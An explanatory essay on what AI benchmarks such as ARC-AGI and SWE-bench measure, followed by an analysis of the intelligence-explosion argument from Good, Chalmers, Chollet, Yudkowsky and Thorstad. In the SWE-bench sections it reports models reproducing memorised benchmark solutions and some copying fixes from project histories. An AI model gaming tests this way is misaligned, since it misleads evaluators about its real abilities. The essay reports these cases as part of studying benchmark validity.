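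Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems that its designers recommended for probing "informal reasoning". A model can fail these problems by misreading the question or miscalculating, even if its reasoning is sound. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, scores fell significantly, probably because models had seen the originals or something close to them in training. Bean and colleagues still regard GSM8K as a generally valid test of school mathematics. They are less sure that its scores support the conclusion most people want to draw, which is about logical reasoning in general.

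The review has limits. When two reviewers examined the same paper, they agreed only moderately, and the sample left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. Judging the tests that figure most in arguments about takeoff requires looking at each one individually.

### What the three versions of ARC-AGI test

ARC-AGI is a useful case because its designers worried about validity from the start. Chollet built the first version in 2019 to test his idea that intelligence is efficient learning, so he had to prevent systems from scoring well through practice.

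*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver then gets a new grid and has two attempts at producing the matching one. Each task follows a different rule and requires only concepts a young child has. The designers also kept the tasks for official scoring private. They intended these features to isolate the ability to infer an unfamiliar rule from very few examples. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

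Version 2 of ARC-AGI, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used more complex rules, which involve several steps or require the solver to work out what symbols mean. It was meant to test how well AI reasoning handles complexity. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 task and about five minutes to solve a version 2 task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version.

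Version 3, from March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions. They have to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning, and then win at least six levels of increasing difficulty. The designers wanted to test how well the player explores, models the game's rules, sets goals and plans. Versions 1 and 2 barely tested exploration or goal-setting, because the solver received all the evidence at the start and knew what to produce.

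### How fast the scores rose

Version 1 remained unsolved for about five years. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. This was brute-force search like Deep Blue's, and hardly the efficient learning that Chollet had in mind. In 2024 the best competition score was 53.5%, from systems that retrained themselves briefly on the examples in each task. Ordinary language models did badly even as they grew larger. Language models' scores rose only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering.

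Progress on version 2 was faster. Within eight months of its release, the best competition entry scored 24% at 20 cents per task. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54% in a harness by the company Poetiq that had it revise its answers repeatedly. On version 3, every frontier model scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

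The foundation doubts that scores on the first two versions still mean what they used to. Keeping the tasks private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train a model on the successful reasoning, until few puzzles of that kind are new to it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says this has probably happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 was given grids of plain numbers and referred in its reasoning to the colours ARC-AGI assigns to them, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the benchmark.

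The model's knowledge that 3 stands for green is good evidence that it had seen ARC-AGI data, but weak evidence about how much its score was inflated, since knowing the color doesn't solve a puzzle. The foundation also accepts that reasoning models have some real ability to handle new problems, and the dispute is over how new these problems still were.

### How version 3 is scored

The score in version 3 depends on how many moves a player makes, to penalise blind trial and error. For each level, the foundation took the median number of moves, *h*, among the people who completed it. An AI that completes the level in a larger number of moves, *a*, gets

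level score = (*h*/*a*)²

An AI that takes twice as many moves as the median person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels count for more. The final score is an average over games.

An ordinary player would score far less than 100%, even though the foundation says that humans can solve every game. About half of the people who complete a level need more moves than the median, and others give up. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. So Astra's lower figure of 62.7% may already be above the human average, though it comes from a different set of games.

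### Two harnesses and one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both harnesses at six reasoning effort settings, which control how long the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
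| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning, and condenses the record when it grows too long.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When its reasoning was kept and the record was condensed, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI gains from a method that raises its scores, but ARC Prize ran the later tests on Astra and found a larger gap in percentage points.

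With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects Astra's score. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes, which are kept, but we can't confirm that from the scores alone.

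ARC Prize now publishes both figures because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares companies' models under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still far above Sol's score.

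For a comparison with people, the adapter seems the fairer of the two, since the human testers could remember their earlier moves and the adapter adds no knowledge of the games. Poetiq's harness for version 2, however, added a method of checking and revising suited to those puzzles, so some of the credit for that 54% belongs to Poetiq's programmers. The harness also raised the cost from 81 cents to $31 per task.

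Hendrycks and colleagues expected developers' substitutes for memory to fail on tasks that take weeks. Astra's result shows that such substitutes can work very well over a game of several hundred moves. A research project is much longer, so the result doesn't settle whether Hendrycks and colleagues were right.

### What Astra's result is evidence of

Deep Blue won without thinking as people do, so it is reasonable to ask how Astra won. Its notes suggest that it used something close to the ability the designers hoped to test. It recorded where the objects were, which rules governed them and which moves it planned, all in its own compact shorthand. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected AI to go on needing more moves than people even after it could win the games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes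 Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

The designers intended the games to test reasoning, not perception. But a person sees a picture of the game, while a model typically receives thousands of numbers as text, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. If that's right, some of the earlier models that scored below 1% may have been able to plan well enough but not to make out the board.

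ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas a researcher often has to decide which question is worth asking and may not know for months whether the answer is any good. The foundation says it is looking into tests of open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement for its next benchmarks. A forecaster can treat Astra's score as strong evidence that AI can quickly learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world, but the score is much weaker evidence about research taste.

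### The audits of SWE-bench

Coding benchmarks are closer to AI research than puzzles are. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard one. It contains 500 problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, then changes the code to try to fix it. A program then runs tests that the model can't see, and the model gets credit only if the changed code passes them all.

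Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. OpenAI deliberately picked hard problems, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%, which is still above Epoch AI's estimate. The true number could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the rest.

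In one problem, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model that fixes the bug correctly but gives its function another name fails. In another problem, the tests check fixes for three separate bugs, but the description covers only one.

Faults like these lower scores, but contamination raises them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original problems or repairs, in some cases word for word. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification code. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release history.

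The best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If none of the 82 flawed problems could be solved legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the slow rise would reflect a shortage of fair problems left to solve rather than a plateau in AI coding ability.

Scores from different companies were not always comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems, because some don't run reliably. A model that solves 360 problems scores 75% if the total is 477 and 72% if it is 500.

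OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision identified 27% of the tasks as broken, while software engineers identified 34%. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor who checked the whole set estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

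Models scored 80% even though roughly 30% of the tasks were broken, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Lax tests, which can accept an incomplete repair, probably explain some of these passes, since the engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Cheating may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

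OpenAI has an interest in finding faults in tests, because faulty tests can make the models it sells look worse. But its audits also exposed memorisation by its own model and overturned its own advice, which makes the audits more believable.

### Whether working code is usable code

A software fix can pass a good set of tests and still be of little use to the people who maintain the software. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how often this happens. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes to accept into three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the latest from autumn 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

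Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this generous adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

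Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but others were more serious because the change broke other code or didn't fix the fault.

METR cautions that the study doesn't show the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. METR also found that acceptance was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is uncertain and mostly disappears if one counts only the best model at each date. The study also doesn't show how the models of 2026 would do.

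For a company automating its own research, the level of a benchmark score matters more than its trend. If half of the code that passes the tests still needs rework, someone has to find out which half, and that takes time however fast the models write. A forecaster who reads a 70% test score as 70% of the work done will expect the process to stop needing people sooner than it will.

### Where scores agree

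Benchmark scores are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how good any one of them is. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. On tests of capabilities such as reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, the rankings mostly agreed, both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. They would not agree this much if contamination and bad grading had reduced the scores to noise.

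But the agreement doesn't show what the tests measure. If reasoning tests measured reasoning specifically, their rankings should match one another more closely than they match the rankings from knowledge tests. Desai and colleagues found that they often didn't, and that two benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to agree more than two that were supposed to measure the same thing. One well-known test of social bias ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can say, and a model can get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

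A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its faults distort every score. If 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are unsolvable, all models lose about the same number of points and the best one still comes first. This matters little to a forecaster who only wants to know which model is ahead. But it makes a score of 90% a poor threshold for predicting when AI can replace programmers, because a model could reach it only by having memorised some of the answers.

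## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

The argument for an intelligence explosion is older than all of these benchmarks, and its original form doesn't mention test scores. I. J. Good stated it in a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With the steps he left implicit written out, his argument is:

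1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. By definition, such a machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. So the machine can design better machines than any person can.
5. People designed this machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
6. The better machine can design a still better one, and so on, until machines leave human intelligence far behind.

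Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 by logic alone, just as a runner who beats everyone at every distance will beat everyone over 800 metres.

Suppose instead that a forecaster calls a machine ultraintelligent when it beats everyone on a set of puzzles and coding problems. Designing AI isn't one of the tasks, so step 4 no longer follows without evidence that machines which do well on them are also better than people at designing AI. Deep Blue met the criterion of its day but couldn't have designed even a better chess program. Adding pieces of AI research to the benchmark would make it better evidence of that ability, but a system can still pass the tests with code that the people maintaining the software would reject.

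Good's definition makes step 4 certain, but it also makes premise 1 hard to establish, because we couldn't know that a machine meets the definition without already knowing that it is better than everyone at designing machines. A benchmark definition makes premise 1 easier to establish but leaves step 4 unproven.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers divides the argument into stages in *The Singularity* (2010). He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

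Chalmers expects AI to lead to AI+ if people create it by an *extendible* method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron isn't obviously extendible, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no cleverer. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's language models come from machine learning, so this part of the argument looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

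The stage from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, which says that whenever one system is more intelligent than another, it is also proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Good's step 6 needs something like this, because it isn't enough for each machine to be better than the last. Suppose one generation is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the next gains 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

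So far, Chalmers assumes that every system has a measurable level of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that predictions of an explosion sometimes rely on ranking systems in this way. But Chalmers also has a version that does without it. He replaces intelligence with two capacities: *G*, which amplifies itself, and *H*, which is something people care about. *G* might be programming ability and *H* the ability to do science. He then needs three assumptions:

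- People can create a system with more *G* than they have themselves.
- Among the systems that follow, an increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in *G*′, the highest level of *G* that a system can give to another system it creates.
- A system with enough *G* will have any given level of *H*.

Suppose people have a programming ability of 100 and can build a system with 110. That system has 1.1 times the human level, so by the second assumption it can build one with at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. That one can build another with at least 133. At this rate, *G* rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If *H* rises a hundredfold only when *G* rises a thousandfold, the hundredfold rise in *H* takes 73 generations.

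This version avoids having to define intelligence or rank a chess engine against a chimpanzee, but it needs a scale for *G* on which percentages are meaningful. Epoch AI's index has an arbitrary zero point, so a 10% rise in it means no more than a 10% rise in degrees Celsius. Chalmers recognises a related problem. If the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. He therefore limits the argument to measures that agree well with intuition, but we can rarely tell by intuition whether one programmer is 10% better than another.

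The blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) defends the view that the argument only requires intelligence to exist in the fuzzy way that other ordinary concepts do. A fuzzy concept is enough to say that people are more intelligent than mice, but not to tell whether successive gains in intelligence stay at 10% or keep halving, and the explosion depends on that difference.

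Chalmers also has to assume that *G* brings *H* with it, which is where the general factor matters. He warns that abilities that go together in people may not do so in AI. In the world that Epoch AI calls contingent, where abilities improve together only because developers work on all of them, AI could become far better at programming without becoming much better at medicine. Chalmers's partial answer is that it is enough for *G* to bring the ability to create systems with *H*, so an AI that knows little medicine might still be very good at building a medical AI.

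Even if all three assumptions hold, people or AI systems may decide not to build their successors. Chalmers considers this the most likely reason an explosion would not happen, and it does not depend on how intelligence is defined.

### Chollet on intelligence and its situation

Chollet attacked the argument in a 2017 essay, two years before he published his own definition of intelligence and the first ARC-AGI puzzles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's main objection, which he makes in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, is that the idea of an explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence as a property that a brain has in isolation.

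Some of his objections, if correct, would mean that Good's machine can't exist. Chollet denies that there is any general intelligence, and cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method can beat chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that the real world doesn't present us with all possible problems equally often, and he uses coin tosses to explain. One rule might always give heads a 73% chance, which is perfect for one particular coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from what it has seen. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads at

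(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next toss about a two-thirds chance of heads. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, but it can't learn a pattern like heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, which a person soon notices. If all sequences were equally likely, neither the fixed rule, Laplace's rule nor a person would beat a 50-50 guess on average. In a world with regularities, Laplace's rule succeeds in more cases than the fixed rule, and a person succeeds in more cases than either.

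This is a good answer to the theorem. Legg and Hutter make the same assumption about the world when they give simple environments more weight. Good's definition may not need this defence, because his machine only has to surpass people at what people do, not at every possible problem. Chollet also pointed out that the AI of 2017 was extremely specialised, for example in playing Go or classifying images, but the leading systems no longer are.

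Chollet has a better objection to the claim that a more intelligent machine would be a better designer. He argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional control over the world. So improving the brain alone might achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't by itself make a factory more productive.

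Yudkowsky replies that people differ too little from one another to show what a much better mind could do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. The smartest chimpanzees can't build rockets, but that doesn't mean humans can't. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience, but says Chollet hasn't shown that it needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself, surpassed the best human players in three days.

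The comparison with chimpanzees is persuasive, but AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Go can be simulated perfectly on a computer, and its rules determine who has won. An AI researcher often has to run a costly experiment to find out whether an idea works. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and describe it as unsolved. They think self-improvement could stall if reliable feedback doesn't grow as quickly as the AI's abilities.

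Chollet also argues that civilisation, not any individual, creates AI, which exposes a gap in step 5. Good compares his machine with "any man", but large teams design AI, using tools and knowledge that many others have built up. A machine could be better than each researcher but worse than the whole research community, and so might not be able to design a better machine than itself. Chalmers's AI+ has the same gap, because he defines it by comparison with the most intelligent human.

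Yudkowsky again answers with chess, noting that Deep Blue surpassed everything civilisation had achieved at the game and that Kasparov once beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online, led by four chess masters. Adding people to a chess game doesn't help much, but research is easier to divide up. A stronger answer is that a company could run many copies of the machine, so the fair comparison is between a community of copies and a community of people. Genewein and colleagues avoid the gap by requiring a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts.

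Chollet's last objection is to step 6. He says civilisation has been improving itself recursively for a long time, yet its progress at solving problems has been linear. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially. They are partly talking about different quantities, problem-solving ability and economic output. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracy and expects that a single AI wouldn't have that problem. He gives no evidence for that explanation in his reply.

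### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, much of what Chollet denies. He accepts that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI may approach the human level. He objects only to the claim that AI's intelligence will then grow faster and faster until it is several orders of magnitude above ours.

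One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where people catch the easy fish first. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put in far more effort as research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad says using AIs as researchers won't change this, because the difficulty lies in the problems and not in who works on them. He adds that bottlenecks and physical limits would slow growth further.

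He also argues that large increases in computing power bring only modest increases in intelligence. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear growth in Elo ratings.

The Elo evidence depends on the choice of scale, though. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much as that opponent. If a program gains 400 rating points every ten years, its rating rises linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's rises tenfold each decade. The same results can therefore be described as linear or exponential progress. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it doesn't support the proportionality thesis, because nobody has shown which scale, if any, matches the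 ability to design AI.

Thorstad is most convincing when he examines the evidence for that thesis. Chalmers supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to invent a computer, while the average person invents nothing important. Thorstad points out that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still to be made. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, because some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. And it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, as self-amplification would require.

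The best available answer to Thorstad is that the argument doesn't need growth to continue forever. Chalmers says that proportionality only has to hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. In the example above, 49 generations of 10% growth were enough for a hundredfold increase. The laws of physics will stop growth eventually, but that matters only if they stop it before superintelligence is reached.

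Research productivity measures what a fixed amount of research effort achieves, but if AI does the research, better AI increases the effort. Falling productivity therefore doesn't settle the matter either. In chip development, growing effort has made up for falling productivity for decades, although Thorstad considers the increases in chip spending unsustainable. Genewein and colleagues describe acceleration and deceleration as "racing against each other" and say it is hard to tell early on which is winning.

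The form of the hypothesis that Thorstad criticizes is also very ambitious. He notes that an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and says that such exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. Many people would still find growth at that rate alarming. A forecaster who only expects AI to compress a decade of research into a year can accept much of his argument.

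Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 working paper with the same title, but "undersupported" in the published abstract. "Undersupported" describes his results better, because he shows that Chalmers gave little evidence for the proportionality thesis, but not that the thesis is false for the next few generations of AI.

### Starting from a formal definition

Genewein and colleagues base their account of the path from AGI to superintelligence on Legg and Hutter's formula, although they say they don't use it literally. The formula gives them a continuous scale with a known maximum, which AIXI, a theoretical agent, reaches by definition. No computer can run AIXI, but some algorithms approximate it more closely with more computing power.

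This helps answer the objection that humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, because the scale has room for better agents than any we know. It doesn't show how far below the top people are, or how hard it is to move up the scale. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for only linear gains.

The formula also doesn't guarantee Good's step 4. A score on Legg and Hutter's scale is an average over all environments, and a realistic AI research project would presumably take many bits to describe, so it would barely affect the score. An agent could therefore score higher than people but be worse at designing AI. Even AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment.

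Genewein and colleagues restore the step through their informal definition of superintelligence as AI that is superhuman at virtually all tasks of human interest, which presumably include AI research. But superintelligence is the end of their path. The path starts with AGI, which they define as AI at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and the median human can't do AI research. To get the process going, they instead argue that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, since today's models already are, and that companies will be able to run large numbers of fast copies. Their argument for self-improvement therefore depends more on uneven abilities and the number of copies than on the formal definition.

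Genewein and colleagues also extend Good's idea of self-improvement, which covered only machines that design better machines. Their example of this kind is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to chip circuits. They add that AI can produce proofs, software and training data that make later systems more capable, even if nobody changes the underlying design. AI systems can also specialise and divide up their work, then use the resources they save to support more specialists.

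Genewein and colleagues say that growth could be explosive, fizzle out fairly quickly, or fall anywhere in between.

### The premises under four definitions

Four of the argument's claims can be easy or hard to defend, depending on how one defines intelligence: that AI will reach the required level, that it will then be able to design better AI, that the improvements will continue for many generations, and that they will extend to other abilities.

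| Definition of intelligence | AI reaches the level | It can design better AI | Improvement continues | Other abilities improve too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test performance | Easy | Hard | Hard to measure | Plausible for now |
| Breadth | Hard | Easy at Good's level, hard at an ordinary adult's | Open | Easy |
| Learning efficiency | Hard to tell | Plausible, with practice | Open, up to a theoretical limit | Plausible, with practice |
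| Skill at AI research | Hard | Easy | Open | Hard |

If intelligence is defined as test performance, AI has already reached the human level on many tests, including the ARC-AGI-3 games. But it is hard to show that winning those games makes a system better at designing AI. Continued growth is also hard to measure, because a test score can't exceed 100% and each harder replacement test measures something slightly different. Benchmark scores are strongly correlated, which is some reason to expect other abilities to improve too, at least while developers keep working on all of them.

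A broad definition of intelligence supports the argument well only if it sets a very high standard. As Good said, an AI that surpassed everyone at everything would surpass everyone at AI research. The improvement wouldn't have to spread to other abilities, because the AI would already surpass everyone at those too. But Hendrycks and colleagues set their standard at a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults can't design a language model. An AI could score all 100 of their points and still be no use for improving AI. GPT-5 scored little more than half the points, so even this lower standard has been hard to meet.

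Learning efficiency is a fitting measure for research, since a good learner can adapt to problems that nobody has solved before. But it is hard to say whether AI has reached the human level, because the answer depends on how one counts its training data. An efficient learner would also need practice before it was good at AI research or medicine. And much of what Genewein and colleagues call self-improvement wouldn't count as a gain in intelligence. If one AI writes a million useful proofs and its successor trains on them, the successor becomes more skilled, but Chollet's formula counts the proofs as experience, so the added skill doesn't raise its score. Only a better design or learning algorithm would make it more intelligent, and AIXI sets a theoretical limit on how efficiently any system can learn from data.

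If intelligence is skill at AI research, the step that was doubtful for test performance becomes true by definition, as long as the AI is compared with the whole research community rather than a single researcher. But it is harder to show that AI has reached that level. AI accounts for 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, so it evidently hasn't yet. Diminishing returns remain an open question. The conclusion is also narrower than Good's, because an explosion in AI research skill wouldn't by itself make AI better at medicine or politics. Chalmers would reply that an AI that was brilliant at AI research could build a system for medicine, but it would still need medical data and a reliable way to tell whether that system's treatments worked.

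## How the choice of measure changes the predicted growth

It is hard to say whether diminishing returns would stop an intelligence explosion, partly because the same results can show shrinking, steady or growing returns in different units. Suppose four successive AI systems complete 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75% of the tasks in a test. The gains shrink from 5 percentage points to 2.5 and then 1.25, so progress seems to be slowing. But the systems fail one task in 10, 20, 40 and 80 respectively, so each is twice as good as the last when measured by tasks per failure.

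| System | Accuracy | Tasks per failure | Doublings since the first system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 95% | 20 | 1 |
| Third | 97.5% | 40 | 2 |
| Fourth | 98.75% | 80 | 3 |

The last column, which rises in a straight line, is a logarithm of the column before it. Elo ratings are likewise logarithms of what Ord calls a player's strength, so the same chess results could count as either linear or exponential progress.

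None of these measures is wrong. Someone marking an exam may want accuracy, while someone who plans to leave the system unsupervised will care more about how many tasks it completes before failing.

### The growth equation

Models of recursive self-improvement usually assume that the speed of AI progress depends on how good AI already is. A common version is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is some measure of AI, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how strongly improvements in AI speed up further progress. Doubling *A* doubles the speed if *r* is 1, quadruples it if *r* is 2, and leaves it unchanged if *r* is 0.

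Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next two go as follows:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 4 years | Linear |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 2 years | Quadratic, between linear and exponential |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | Exponential |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | Hyperbolic, infinite after two years |

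In the last row, the doublings take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years in total, so *A* passes every finite number within two years. This is a *finite-time singularity*, which means that a quantity in a mathematical model reaches infinity at a definite date. Any *r* above 1 produces one, though at *r* = 1.1 it would take almost 15 years.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbola could still describe part of an intelligence explosion well, just as an exponential describes a population's growth until space runs short.

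### The same growth on a logarithmic scale

Suppose a second forecaster uses *B* = log *A* instead of *A*. The speed of *B* is the speed of *A* divided by *A*, so

d*B*/d*t* = *kA*^(*r*−1) = *k*e^((*r*−1)*B*)

If *r* is 1, the right-hand side equals *k*, and exponential growth in *A* becomes a straight line in *B*. If *r* is 0.5, *A* rises faster and faster while *B* rises more and more slowly. A forecaster who uses *A* and one who uses *B* will then disagree about whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, even though each is right about their own measure.

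If *r* is 2, both curves accelerate, but *B* rises much less steeply. By the time *A* has grown about a thousandfold, *B* has only gone from 0 to 10, counted in doublings. Switching to the logarithm doesn't change the date of the singularity, however. Both curves reach infinity after two years, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit.

Defining an intelligence explosion as progress that keeps getting faster is therefore a problem, because growth with an *r* of 0.5 meets the definition on one measure but not on the other. A stricter definition, which requires growth to be faster than exponential, has the same problem. If *A* grows exponentially, e^*A* grows faster than exponentially, so the same progress can meet the definition or fail it depending on which measure the forecaster uses.

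Even the value of *r* depends on the measure. If a forecaster replaces *A* with its square, an *r* of 2 becomes 1.5 and an *r* of 0.5 becomes 0.75. But an *r* above 1 stays above 1, so the prediction of a singularity does not change.

### When two measures disagree about a singularity

Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. If one measure has a singularity, any similar measure has one at the same time. *A* and log *A* are similar, but tasks per failure and accuracy are not, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

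Suppose a system starts at 10 tasks per failure and follows the last row of the table of growth rates, so that the number doubles after a year, again after six more months, again after another three, and so on, reaching infinity after two years. Over the same period, the system's accuracy rises in a straight line by 5 percentage points a year, from 90% at the start to 95% after 12 months, 97.5% after 18 and 98.75% after 21. After two years, the number of tasks per failure is infinite only because the system no longer makes mistakes on this test.

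Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the coordinates he used. The singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

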